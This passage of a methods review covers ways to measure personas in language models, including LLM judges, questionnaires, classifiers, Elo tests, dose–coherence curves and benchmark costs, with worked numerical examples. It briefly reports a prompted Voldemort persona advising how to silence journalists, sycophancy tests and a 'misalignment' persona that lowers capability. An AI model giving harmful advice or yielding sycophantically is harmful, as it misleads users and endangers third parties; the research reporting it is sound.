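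Frequency is the share of answers in which the trait appears at all. A model that is sarcastic in 90% of its answers, with a strength of 50 out of 100, averages 45 if its other answers score zero. So does a model that is sarcastic in 50% of its answers with a strength of 90, although users would find the two very different. A study should therefore report how many answers pass a stated threshold and how strong the trait is in those answers, as well as the overall average.

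A judge that scores only the strength of a trait may reward caricature. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained models repeatedly on their own answers to see whether traits would grow. In one run, the trait was a superstitious optimism that they call "lucky". By the last round, the judge was giving the model close to the maximum score, but most of the model's answers were lucky emojis repeated over and over.

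Maiya and colleagues report a similar case from activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activations. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards sarcasm and asked it about vaccines, it answered in capitals and joined dozens of words with hyphens. A separate coherence score would catch both cases, but a fluent caricature could still pass. It is safer to ask the judge separately how strong the trait is, whether that amount suits the message and whether the answer exaggerates it.

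### Personality questionnaires

Personality psychologists distinguish between self-reports, ratings by observers and direct records of behaviour, and *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) applies the same distinction to language models. Questionnaires produce self-reports. The Big Five Inventory, for example, has 44 statements such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and the respondent rates each from 1 to 5. Averages of these ratings give scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The test costs very little to run and needs no judge.

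A model's description of itself in a questionnaire may not match its behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve chat models a system prompt for an agreeable persona and had them fill in the questionnaire. They also tested the models for sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion, by recording whether each model changed its answer to a moral dilemma when shown the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion. A second experiment used a persona with strong self-control and a game in which the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, at the risk of hitting a bad one.

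The researchers then used a regression to predict from the scores whether the persona prompt had been present. For self-reported agreeableness, the coefficient was between 3.6 and 4.4, depending on the style of prompt, so an increase of one standard deviation in the score multiplied the odds that the prompt was present by at least 37. For sycophancy, the coefficient was between −0.05 and 0.32, so the same increase multiplied the odds by at most 1.4. The self-control persona showed a similar contrast, with coefficients of 2.2 to 2.9 for the questionnaire and −0.14 to 0.20 for the card game.

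This is good evidence that a questionnaire can't stand in for a test of behaviour, but weaker evidence that prompted personas are superficial. An assistant can be warm and polite without changing its mind about a moral dilemma, so sycophancy may be a poor measure of agreeableness. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that broad traits predict particular acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. The 2025 experiment also didn't include any model trained towards a persona, so it doesn't show whether training would have changed behaviour more than prompting did.

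The 2026 study tested whether self-reports would predict behaviour better if the broad statements were replaced with ones about a specific act, such as intending to turn over cards carefully in this game. When eleven models answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation, the correlation between answers and behaviour averaged 0.40 over risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. For the best Big Five trait on each task, it was 0.07 at most. But when the task came in a fresh conversation, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while the one for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Much of the agreement on sycophancy had apparently depended on the model's questionnaire answers being in the same conversation as the task. Persona prompts made the self-reports more consistent from one conversation to the next, but they did not restore the correlation with behaviour in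 any of the nine models that had lost it.

A chatbot's self-reports can be inaccurate even when a questionnaire asks about chatbot habits instead of human traits. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about habits such as needless disclaimers and refusals. The models' self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their answers. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while human raters found it much more guarded. These correlations compare the default behaviour of different models. A persona that changes one model a great deal might show up more clearly in its self-reports.

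Questionnaires can also bias a comparison of prompting and training. A model with "I am sarcastic" in its system prompt can answer a question about its sarcasm by repeating the prompt. The pipeline of Maiya and colleagues may instead favor the trained model, because its last stage trains the model on its own self-descriptions. Either method could therefore score higher even if both models talk to users in the same way.

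TRAIT, an older test, has models make decisions instead of describing themselves. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, had found that chat models of the time refused about half of the questions in the Big Five Inventory, and that reversing the order of the options changed 62% of the answers. They used GPT-4 to turn 71 statements from human questionnaires into 8,000 multiple-choice items about situations. One item based on "I'm outgoing and sociable" is a question from someone who walks to clear their mind and finds that inviting friends spoils the peace. Two of the four options suit a sociable adviser, and the other two a reserved one. With TRAIT, refusals dropped to about 3%, but the order of the options still changed about a third of the answers on the Big Five items.

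Lee and colleagues also tested three simple prompts that told a model to be high or low in a trait. On a scale where 100 means always choosing a matching option, the average was 85.2, with GPT-4 at 95.2 and Llama 2 7B at 73.3. Fine-tuning could therefore have improved GPT-4's score by less than five points over a simple prompt, and the possible gain is probably even smaller for current models. The test is also easier than conversation, since the model only has to recognise what a sociable adviser would say. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) derived realistic situations directly from the statements in its questionnaire, but the self-reports of 25 models still predicted their choices poorly.

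### An LLM judge's rating from 0 to 100

Most recent studies of personas have a second model read each answer and rate the trait. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used a typical version. Their judge, GPT-4.1, receives the question, the answer and a rubric for one trait, and replies with a single token. The researchers don't simply record that token. They look at the judge's 20 most probable tokens and take a weighted average of the numbers among them:

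$$s_p(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k \in K} k\, q(k)}{\sum_{k \in K} q(k)}$$

Here $K$ is the set of whole numbers from 0 to 100 that appear among the 20 tokens, and $q(k)$ is the probability of the number $k$. Suppose the judge gives 70 a probability of 0.5, 80 a probability of 0.3, 75 a probability of 0.1, and words the remaining 0.1. The numerator is $35 + 24 + 7.5 = 66.5$ and the denominator is 0.9, so the score is 73.9, compared with 70 if we used only the most probable token.

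The average picks up small differences that a single number from the judge would hide. But an average of 50 can mean either that the judge rates the trait as moderate or that its probability is split between 0 and 100. The calculation works when every number is a single token, which *Steering at the Source* (2026) notes is true of OpenAI's models. A judge that writes 74 as a 7 followed by a 4 needs a different calculation.

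Bas and Novak count a score as missing if the judge refuses or assigns a total probability below 0.25 to the numbers. A comparison should report how often this happens for each method. If the judge refuses to rate the nastiest answers, and one method produces more of them, that method will look milder than it is.

Some studies ask the judge to explain its score before giving it. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that its judge agreed better with human annotators when it gave the score first. This order also reduced the tokens per judgement from about 150 to 10. That judge was rating something simpler than a persona, so it would be worth testing both orders against a small set of human ratings.

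A more serious error is that the judge may respond to something other than the trait. Contreras had people and a panel of three LLM judges rate verbosity, defined as padding such as disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers. The LLM judges' ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. If training makes answers longer or shorter, such a judge could report a change in the trait when only the length has changed. Comparing with the neutral-trained model helps, provided its answers changed in length by a similar amount.

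Small differences on this scale are not very reliable because scores vary between repeated runs. To allow for this, Roe and colleagues counted a trait as having grown only when its score rose by at least 15 points.

### A classifier that guesses the persona

A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. Maiya and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small language model, to read an answer and predict which of their eleven personas had produced it. They trained it on ordinary answers from prompted models, steered models and two stages of their own pipeline. This mix mattered because a classifier trained only on fine-tuned models might fail to recognise the same persona in a prompted model.

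The reported F1 score combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of answers labelled sarcastic that came from the sarcastic persona, and recall is the share of that persona's answers that the classifier labels sarcastic.

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the classifier correctly labels 90 of 100 sarcastic answers but also labels 30 humorous ones as sarcastic. Recall is 0.90, precision is 0.75 (90 out of 120), and F1 is about 0.82.

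A classifier is fast, gives the same result every time and needs no rubric. But it measures how easy a persona is to recognise, which is only loosely related to strength. A faint but distinctive habit, such as one favourite phrase, can be enough for a perfect score, and a caricature is easier to recognise than a subtle character. The score also depends on the other personas. Sarcasm is harder to pick out when one of them is humorous than when they are all poetic or mathematical. Since every answer must get one of eleven persona labels, even a plain answer gets one. Adding a twelfth label for the original model's answers would fix this.

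A trait classifier's accuracy can depend heavily on the task. Lee and colleagues trained one on TRAIT and tested it on statements from a questionnaire that was not in its training data. It distinguished a high level of a given trait from a low one 94% of the time, but identified the right trait out of five only 65% of the time.

### Pairwise comparison

A judge can read two answers and pick the one that shows more of the trait, instead of scoring each answer separately. This avoids having to define what a sarcasm score of 70 means. *FATE-5* (2026) has two models with different random personality profiles talk for ten turns, and the evaluator picks the speaker with more of a given trait. People made the same judgment for 50 dialogues. Comparing one half of their ratings with the other gave a reliability of 0.90, and they chose "I don't know" only 5.2% of the time.

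To compare a prompted model with a trained one, it is simpler to show the judge both models' answers to the same question than to have the models talk to each other, because in a dialogue one may pick up the other's tone. The share of comparisons a model wins does not measure how much stronger its trait is, though it is often read that way. A model that is very slightly more sarcastic on every question could win every comparison, while one that is far more sarcastic on half of the questions and slightly less sarcastic on the rest would win only half.

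### The revealed-preference test

Maiya and colleagues used comparisons in another way, to find out which traits a model tends to show when it has a choice. They first drew up a list of about 150 single-word traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive". The test then runs as follows:

1. A system prompt names two traits from the list, picked at random, and tells the model to adopt one of them without saying which.
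2. The model answers an ordinary user's message from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots.
3. A judge, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the answer and decides which of the two traits the model chose.

The chosen trait counts as the winner. The researchers collected 25,000 judgements per test, so each trait took part in about 330 contests. There are about 11,000 possible pairs, and each came up only about twice. Elo scores, which come from chess, turn this thin set of results into a single ranking. For traits $A$ and $B$ with current scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected result for $A$ is

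$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

and after the contest the score of $A$ becomes

$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 if $A$ won and 0 if it lost, and $K$ sets the size of each step. Suppose that "pedantic" stands at 1000, "supportive" at 1200 and $K$ is 32. The expected result for "pedantic" is $1/(1 + 10^{0.5})$, or 0.24. If the judge decides that the model was being pedantic, that trait gains $32 \times 0.76$, about 24 points, and rises to 1024. "Supportive" loses the same amount and falls to 1176. Had the favourite won, only about 8 points would have changed hands.

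The test doesn't rely on a model's description of itself, and it covers many traits that nobody thought to train. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training with the "loving" constitution, so the same constitution had made the models' characters more similar. The researchers also varied the instruction, telling the model to choose the trait it would most like to adopt, the trait that felt most like itself, or either trait at random.

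Elo scores are relative, however. The winner gains exactly the points the loser loses, so the average never changes, and training that raises some traits' scores has to lower others. Maiya and colleagues take the fall in opposing traits as a sign that the model has learned the spirit of the constitution. Which traits fell is better evidence of this than the fact that some did, since the kinder constitutions lowered the scores of traits such as arrogance. A high score also doesn't mean that a trait is strong in ordinary conversation, because the model was told to show one of two traits.

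Another weakness is that the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the teacher in training, so it may detect the style of warmth it taught more readily than another judge would. Maiya and colleagues warn of circularity and recommend human raters and other judges. They used the test to compare models before and after training. It would be awkward to use on a prompted model because the system prompt would have to contain both the persona and the instruction to pick one of two traits, and the result might depend mostly on how the model handles the conflict between them.

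### Choices and actions

Tasks such as the card game and the sycophancy test measure what a model does. Berczi, Kim and colleagues built Personascope, a set of 30 test items published in June 2026, partly because a persona's name reveals little about how it behaves. They gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in several ways. With biographical examples in its context, the model introduced itself as Voldemort but refused to explain how a leader can silence critical journalists. With a system prompt, it also introduced itself as Voldemort, but it gave the advice in character.

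Tasks suit traits that affect decisions, such as caution or flattery. Sarcasm is a way of talking, so the nearest equivalent to a task is to count features of the text. Counts are easy to make and repeat, but they can measure the wrong thing. Contreras counted phrases typical of refusals as a sign of guardedness, and the count correlated at −0.42 with human ratings of guardedness, so models that used more of these phrases tended to seem less guarded to readers. He checked every count against human ratings before interpreting it, and did not interpret this one.

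### How the wording of a question distorts the score

Each item in Personascope has a prompt and a rubric that sorts answers into categories, and its score is the share of answers in the target category. Berczi and colleagues found that some early results shrank or disappeared when they replaced leading questions with open ones. One item, the "subordinate-aide" probe, has a fine-tuned model step out of character and describe something. Its score fell from 0.80 with the leading wording to 0.00 with the open one. Another item tested whether a Voldemort model would explain away knowledge that the character couldn't have, and its score fell from 0.94 to 0.55. A third measured how often models whose persona was tied to a special tag acknowledged playing a role, and its score fell from 0.95 to 0.45.

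Most of their tests used small samples, but a drop from 0.80 to zero is hard to explain by chance. If they had used only the leading version of the question, they would have reported a striking feature of the fine-tuned persona that the model showed only when the question suggested it.

In a comparison of methods, most test questions should not mention the trait or hint at it, because a leading question acts as a prompt for the trait. If the question is "What's your most sarcastic take on Mondays?", the original model is no longer an unprompted baseline, and the model fine-tuned for sarcasm no longer shows its default behavior. Questions that invite sarcasm without naming it, such as a complaint about a cancelled train, can form a second group with a separate score.

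### Checks on the judge

The judge should not be told which method produced an answer. It needs the question, the answer and the rubric, but not the system prompt or the model's name. The same applies to human raters. In *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (2026), the annotator worked in random order without seeing the model, the persona condition or the LLM judge's score. Hiding labels may not be enough if one method always produces short paragraphs and the other produces lists. A researcher can test for this by asking the judge to guess the method. If the guesses are accurate, the ratings may partly reflect style.

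A second judge should come from a different company, and neither judge should have written training answers or helped to choose the prompt. Berczi and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rescore four versions of Voldemort that GPT-4.1 had already judged. Identity scores moved by at most 0.01. The score for harmful behaviour under the system prompt fell from 0.64 to 0.58, but the ranking of the methods did not change. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used one of the models under test as the judge, so it compared that judge with GPT-4.1-mini on answers from a third model.

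Two judges can make the same mistake, though. In Contreras's study, the models' self-reports of how responsive they were correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings of the same behaviour. The difference is based on 25 models and is barely statistically significant, but it is still a reason not to treat agreement between language models as a substitute for human ratings.

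Human checks of the judge are often too easy. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), people compared pairs in which the judge had rated one answer below 20 and the other above 70. Agreement on such pairs shows that the judge can distinguish sarcasm from its absence, but not that it can distinguish a 70 from a 74. *Steering at the Source* made its pairs somewhat harder by using only coherent answers, so raters couldn't rely on one being garbled, but it had just ten pairs per persona. *PERSONA* (2026) had three experts rate 200 responses and found an average correlation of 0.91 between their ratings and the judge's.

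A judge whose ratings have a correlation of 0.91 with human ratings can still be biased towards one method. Suppose the judge gives the trait-trained model an average of 74 and the prompted model 70, while human raters using the same scale give them 68 and 69. The judge rates the trained model six points higher than people do, but the prompted model only one point higher. That five-point difference is enough to reverse the result, yet the judge may still rank most individual answers as people do. Human raters should therefore score answers from every condition, and the study should report the average gap between judge and human ratings for each method.

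In pairwise comparisons, a judge may prefer whichever answer comes first, so it should see every pair in both orders. Maiya and colleagues did this when they compared answers for coherence, and kept only the verdicts that stayed the same after the swap. Discarding the other verdicts removes the bias but can exaggerate the winner's lead. If one model wins 30 of 100 pairs in both orders, the other wins 10, and the verdict flips in the remaining 60, discarding the flips gives the first model a win rate of 75%. Counting each flip as a tie, worth half a win, gives 60%, which better reflects how often the judge could see a difference.

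The rubric should be written independently, just as the final test questions have to be separate from the development questions. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a single request to a language model produces the instructions that bring out a trait, 40 questions to test it and the rubric for scoring it. This is convenient for surveying many traits, but all three are then based on the same idea of the trait. If a constitution tells the model to use irony to highlight contradictions, and the rubric rewards exactly that, the judge will score how well the model follows that instruction and may miss other kinds of sarcasm. Someone who has seen neither the constitution nor the training answers should write the rubric, starting from an ordinary definition of the trait.

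## How to separate the trait from damage to coherence and capability

A model can get a high trait score because its answers have become worse. Bas and Novak compared prompting with activation steering on 50 behaviours. For personality traits such as extraversion, steering had a slightly higher average trait score, 90.8 against 87.9 for a prompted Llama model. But across all 50 behaviours, the steered answers averaged 49.3 out of 100 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance to the question, while prompted answers averaged about 88 and 80. Steering may have damaged the personality answers less than average, but anyone who chose a method from the trait scores alone would miss the damage.

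Fine-tuning can cause the same problem, as in the model that answered with rows of lucky emojis. A researcher therefore has to measure how each method affects the rest of the answer, and ideally compare the methods at settings where they damage it equally.

### What coherence and capability measure

Coherence is whether a response is fluent, consistent and on topic. Capability is whether the model can do a task correctly, such as recalling a fact or solving an arithmetic problem. A fluent answer that places Madrid on the Danube is coherent but wrong. A model that writes garbled text can still do well on the many benchmarks that only check which answer option it gives the highest probability.

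*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measured coherence with a judge prompt taken from earlier work on persona vectors. A score of 0 means the text makes no sense, 50 means the model is rambling, and 100 means it clearly understood the question and shows no hallucinations or other signs of confusion. Under the same prompt, a completely incorrect answer can still score 100. These instructions conflict when a confident answer contains an invented fact. One of the study's three traits was a tendency to hallucinate, so a model could lose coherence points for clearly showing that trait.

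The same difficulty arises with some milder personas. The "impulsive" assistant of Maiya and colleagues is supposed to blurt out opinions and jump between ideas. When a user asked about differential geometry, the trained Llama went from curved surfaces to black holes to machine learning, then apologised for getting carried away. A judge could reasonably call this less coherent than the original model's numbered list, but the response follows the constitution used to train the persona.

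A researcher can estimate how much a trait lowers coherence scores even when it is expressed well by having people write about twenty good answers in the persona and giving them to the same judge. If these answers average 85, a model that scores 83 has lost almost no coherence beyond what the trait itself accounts for.

### How to vary the dose

A method's trait score depends on its dose, meaning how strongly the researcher applies it. For each method, the researcher can measure trait strength and coherence at several doses and plot one against the other to get a trait–coherence curve.

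Bas and Novak's steering results show why testing at only one strength isn't enough. As the steering coefficient increased from 1 to 20, trait expression typically rose, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then declined, while coherence fell throughout. The same trait score could therefore come from a low coefficient with readable answers or a high one with very poor answers.

With fine-tuning, the simplest way to vary the dose is to multiply the adapter by a factor $\lambda$:

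$$W_0 + \lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Scaling the adapter by $\lambda$ gives the original model at $\lambda = 0$ and the trained one at $\lambda = 1$. Values above 1 exaggerate the effects of training. Maiya and colleagues released adapters for their eleven personas, so anyone could plot a curve over $\lambda$ for each persona without training a new model. They merged the adapters from their two training stages before release, so $\lambda$ would scale both stages together. They report results only at $\lambda = 1$. The trait may not grow in proportion to $\lambda$, so it is safer to test five or six values than to assume, for example, that $\lambda = 0.5$ produces half as much sarcasm.

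The number of training steps is another kind of dose. A researcher can save the model at regular intervals and test each copy. But early and late copies may differ in which parts of the persona they show as well as how strongly they show them, if for example the model learns to write short sentences long before it learns irony.

The obvious way to vary a prompt's dose is to change its wording, for example from "be slightly sarcastic" to "be extremely sarcastic", or to include more or fewer statements from the constitution. This is realistic, but the steps are uneven, and a prompt meant to be stronger may not have a stronger effect.

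Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, offer a finer control, which uses contrastive decoding. At each token, the same model computes its scores for the next token twice, once with the trait's system prompt and once with a default one such as "You are a helpful assistant". These scores, called logits, determine the probabilities. The software then combines them:

$$z = z^{\text{trait}} + \gamma\,\left(z^{\text{trait}} - z^{\text{default}}\right)$$

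The constant $\gamma$ sets the dose. (Dong and colleagues call it $\alpha$, which already has another meaning in LoRA.) Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the ordinary prompted model, and higher values push it further from the default. Values between $-1$ and $0$ give a weaker dose than the prompt itself, and at $\gamma = -1$ only the default scores remain.

In terms of probabilities, each token receives a weight of

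$$p^{\text{trait}} \times \left(\frac{p^{\text{trait}}}{p^{\text{default}}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Suppose an answer could start with "Brilliant" or "You". "Brilliant" has a probability of 0.20 under the sarcastic prompt and 0.02 under the default one, and "You" has 0.40 and 0.50. At $\gamma = 1$ the weight of "Brilliant" is $0.20 \times 10 = 2$ and that of "You" is $0.40 \times 0.8 = 0.32$, so the sarcastic opening goes from half as likely as the plain one to about six times as likely. But a stray token with a probability of 0.001 under the sarcastic prompt and 0.000001 under the default gets a weight of $0.001 \times 1000 = 1$, which makes it about three times as likely as "You". A heavy dose can therefore damage the text by making stray tokens likely.

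Dong and colleagues tested five open models at doses of 0, 1 and 2. In one test, of instructions about format and length, Llama 3.1 8B followed 71.8% of the instructions at a dose of 0, 80.3% at 1 and 76.7% at 2. Qwen 2.5 14B followed 66.9%, 68.0% and 61.0%. Both models improved at a dose of 1, but at 2 Llama lost part of its gain and Qwen fell below its score at 0.

They also tried five wordings of the same system prompts on one model. Scores ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% with ordinary prompting and from 65.0% to 68.6% at the stronger dose of 1. The wording that scored lowest with ordinary prompting scored highest at the stronger dose. A curve drawn from one wording may therefore reflect that wording as much as prompting in general.

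Contrastive decoding roughly doubles the computation and requires access to the logits, which many hosted models don't provide in full. A developer who only writes a system prompt gets the result at $\gamma = 0$, so the plot should mark that point. The same formula could also vary the dose of fine-tuning, with the trait-trained model's logits in place of $z^{\text{trait}}$ and the original model's in place of $z^{\text{default}}$. Both methods would then have the same kind of dose control, so a difference between their curves couldn't be explained by a difference in the kind of control.

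The plot should also include the neutral-trained model at the same values of $\lambda$. If its coherence falls as far as the trait-trained model's, a gentler training run might avoid the damage.

### Comparing at equal coherence

Suppose that a study measures sarcasm and coherence at several doses of each method and gets these averages. The numbers are invented.

| Method and dose | Trait strength | Coherence |
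|---|---|---|
| Prompted, $\gamma = 0$ | 66 | 92 |
| Prompted, $\gamma = 1$ | 76 | 84 |
| Prompted, $\gamma = 2$ | 80 | 72 |
| Trait-trained, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 50 | 94 |
| Trait-trained, $\lambda = 0.75$ | 66 | 86 |
| Trait-trained, $\lambda = 1$ | 78 | 74 |

At matched coherence, the ordinary prompted model shows the trait more strongly than the trained model, by 66 to about 54. The prompted model's coherence is 92, which the trained model reaches at a dose between $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.75$. Coherence drops from 94 to 86 between those doses, and 92 is a quarter of the way down, so the trait strength there is about $50 + 0.25 \times 16 = 54$. A study that didn't vary the dose would compare the prompted model only with the fully trained one, and would report that training gives the stronger trait, by 78 to 66, even though the fully trained model is 18 points less coherent.

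Matching the models at a coherence of 80 instead gives trait scores of about 77 for the prompted model and 72 for the trained one. Prompting still leads, but by 5 points instead of 12. If the curves had crossed, the stronger method would have depended on how much incoherence the developer could accept.

Heyman and Vandeputte used this kind of matching on real models. They compared prompting with several forms of activation steering, not with fine-tuning, but the procedure works for any method with adjustable strength. They start with a range of steering coefficients from 0 to 10, try the midpoint, sample ten answers to each of 20 questions and have a judge score their coherence. If the average is above the target, they try a higher coefficient, and if it is below, a lower one. After several rounds, they take the two results with coherence just above and just below the target and interpolate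 between their trait scores.

The table gives trait scores for Qwen 2.5 7B at two coherence targets, averaged over the three traits evil, sycophantic and hallucinating. "Trait alignment at coherence 80" is the trait score when answers average 80 for coherence. The other target is the prompted model's coherence.

| Method | Trait at coherence 80 | Trait at the prompted model's coherence |
|---|---|---|
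| Standard steering at one layer | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Steering at one layer, trained to imitate a prompt | 83.3 | 60.9 |
| Steering at every layer, trained to imitate a prompt | 96.8 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | – | 71.6 |

When coherence is equal, as in the last column, only steering at every layer beats the prompt's score of 71.6, although all three forms of steering score higher than the prompt in the middle column. Standard steering drops to less than half of the prompt's score at equal coherence. On Llama 3.1 8B, where the prompt scores 95.7, the one-layer method trained to imitate a prompt scores 98.8 at coherence 80 but only 74.7 at the prompted model's coherence.

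The prompted models evidently scored above 80 on coherence, since every steering method in the study lost trait strength when its coherence was matched to theirs. A target of 80 therefore let steering damage coherence more than the prompt had. Matching to the prompted model is a better default for a comparison with fine-tuning, because developers already use that model and it needs no special decoding. A study that can draw both curves should report both.

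Average coherence can hide how the damage is distributed, just as average trait strength can hide how often the trait appears. It is better to keep every answer and also report the share that meet both a trait threshold and a coherence threshold, for example scores of at least 50 for the trait and 80 for coherence. If incoherent answers were discarded before averaging the trait scores, a method that breaks down on difficult questions would be tested only on easy ones.

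Some benchmarks combine the scores instead. AxBench, which Heyman and Vandeputte also used, has a judge rate how well an answer expresses a concept, how fluent it is and how relevant it is, each from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean, $3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c)$, which is low whenever any of the three ratings is low. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 give 1.0, although their ordinary average is 1.5. This penalises caricature, but a higher combined score can still hide a loss on one rating. On the smaller of two Gemma models, steering at every layer scored 0.871 overall and prompting scored 0.720. Steering was better at expressing the concept (1.064 against 0.719), but its answers were less relevant (1.427 against 1.760).

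### How coherent are trained and prompted personas?

Maiya and colleagues gave 500 ordinary questions to the trained and prompted versions of each model and used GLM 4.5 Air to choose the more coherent answer in each pair, "given alignment with desired traits". Averaged over the eleven personas, the trained version won 89.2% of the judged pairs for Llama 3.1 8B, 93.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 56.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The standard errors are between four and six points, so the Gemma result is compatible with no difference.

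These are large wins for two of the three models, but each method was tested at only one strength, with the full constitution for the prompted models and the full adapter for the trained ones. Maiya and colleagues suggest that Gemma did well because, when prompted, it exaggerated the traits less than Llama and Qwen did. If so, a weaker prompt might have closed much of the gap for those two models. The judge's instruction also mixes coherence with the trait, since an answer could lose for dropping the persona.

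The judge was again the teacher model, GLM, but one comparison suggests that a preference for its own style doesn't fully explain the results. The fully trained models also beat the versions that had only been through the first stage, in 77.0% of pairs for Llama, 75.4% for Qwen and 87.9% for Gemma. The student models generated the training data for the last stage themselves, so there is no obvious reason why that stage would bring them closer to GLM's style.

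The results for prompting are also hard to reconcile with those of Bas and Novak. Maiya and colleagues' trained Llama beat the steered Llama in 78.4% of pairs and the prompted Llama in an even larger share. This suggests that the judge rated the prompted Llama as less coherent than the steered one, whereas Bas and Novak, who steered the same model, found prompting far more coherent than steering. One possible cause is the length of the prompt. Bas and Novak used a single line ("You are …"), while Maiya and colleagues used a whole constitution, and a small model may exaggerate a persona when given ten statements about its character. The studies also steered at different strengths and asked their judges different questions. Scoring responses to both prompts with the same judge would be an easy way to test whether prompt length matters.

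### Whether training a persona costs capability

Maiya and colleagues tested three of their personas on five standard benchmarks. TruthfulQA has questions that invite popular misconceptions, and WinoGrande is the ambiguous-word test mentioned earlier. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. ARC Challenge has school science questions, and MMLU has exam questions in many subjects. The table shows the change in score from the original model, in percentage points.

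| Model and persona | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, flourishing | −3.0 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −3.2 | −3.3 |
| Llama, loving | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.2 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| Llama, misalignment | −11.8 | −3.8 | −4.1 | −17.3 | −13.5 |
| Qwen, flourishing | −6.8 | +10.7 | +1.2 | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| Qwen, loving | −7.3 | +10.5 | +0.1 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| Qwen, misalignment | −19.1 | +7.7 | −1.0 | −6.3 | −0.6 |
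| Gemma, flourishing | +0.6 | +1.5 | +6.0 | −1.7 | −1.1 |
| Gemma, loving | +2.7 | +3.4 | +5.3 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| Gemma, misalignment | −8.1 | +0.6 | +3.7 | −9.7 | −3.8 |

Maiya and colleagues conclude that character training does not degrade capability, except with the misalignment persona. This is reasonable for most of the other results, but Qwen's TruthfulQA score drops by about four standard errors with each of the two kinder personas. Llama trained on the flourishing persona also scores slightly worse on every benchmark.

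The table has no prompted condition, so it can't show whether training preserves capability better or worse than a system prompt would. BIG5-CHAT, which the next section covers, tested both methods on reasoning. Filling the gap here would require running the same benchmarks on the original model with each constitution in its system prompt, and on a neutral-trained model.

A claim of "no loss of capability" also needs a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss the researcher would accept, fixed before the test. A method passes if the whole confidence interval for its loss is below the margin. With a margin of five points, the loving Llama passes on HellaSwag. Its loss is 2.2 points, with an interval of about 0.8 to 3.6 if we treat the two runs as independent, so the loss is probably real but acceptable. On MMLU the loss is almost the same, 2.1 points, but the standard errors are much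 larger, and the interval goes from a gain of about 7 points to a loss of about 11. This result can't establish that capability is intact, even though a conventional test would find no significant difference.

Both models answer the same questions, so comparing them question by question would usually give a narrower interval. The right margin of acceptable loss depends on the use. A developer of a homework tutor might accept a loss of one point, and a developer of a joke-telling companion might accept five.

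### Persona prompts and factual accuracy

In a larger but older experiment, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, 2023) tested how persona prompts using 162 roles, such as lawyer, mother and AI assistant, affected accuracy on 2,410 MMLU questions. They told the model either that it had the role or that it was talking to someone who did, and compared both with asking the question alone. A later version of the paper covers nine open models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

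No role produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy over using no role. Most had no significant effect, and some lowered accuracy, more often with Llama 3 70B than with the smaller Llama. Two Qwen models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, were insensitive to all 162 roles. Choosing the best role for each question would have raised accuracy considerably, but Zheng and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which role that was. Much of this apparent gain may be luck, since with 162 attempts at a multiple-choice question, at least one will often be right by chance.

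The experiment is good evidence against the once common idea that telling a model it is an expert makes it more accurate. It doesn't settle the question for a sarcastic or loving persona, because an occupation is different from a manner of speaking and a one-line role is a much weaker intervention than a constitution. The models are also at least two years old. More recently, Dong and colleagues reported the accuracy of models told to act as strong students of mathematics, but reported no run without a persona for comparison.

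### Errors that come from the answer's format

A persona can lower a benchmark score without changing the model's knowledge. Suppose a test requires a single-letter answer and the sarcastic model replies, "Oh, a tough one. Could it be the only option that obeys gravity?" Software that looks for a letter will mark this wrong.

Suppose the original model answers 160 of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly, or 80%. With a sarcastic prompt, the scoring software finds 148 correct letters, 32 wrong ones and 20 answers with no letter, for a score of 74%. A person who reads those 20 answers finds that 12 clearly indicate the right option. The prompted model has also answered 160 questions correctly, so the entire six-point loss comes from the format. A study should therefore report unreadable answers as a separate category and have a person or a second model check them. Format errors are a real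 problem if the developer's own software needs a single letter, but they are not a loss of knowledge.

Maiya and colleagues avoided this problem because their benchmarks compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, and the model writes nothing. However, a persona might reason badly when it writes out a solution in character, and these benchmarks would not detect that. Using both kinds of test on a subset of the questions would show whether the scoring method matters.

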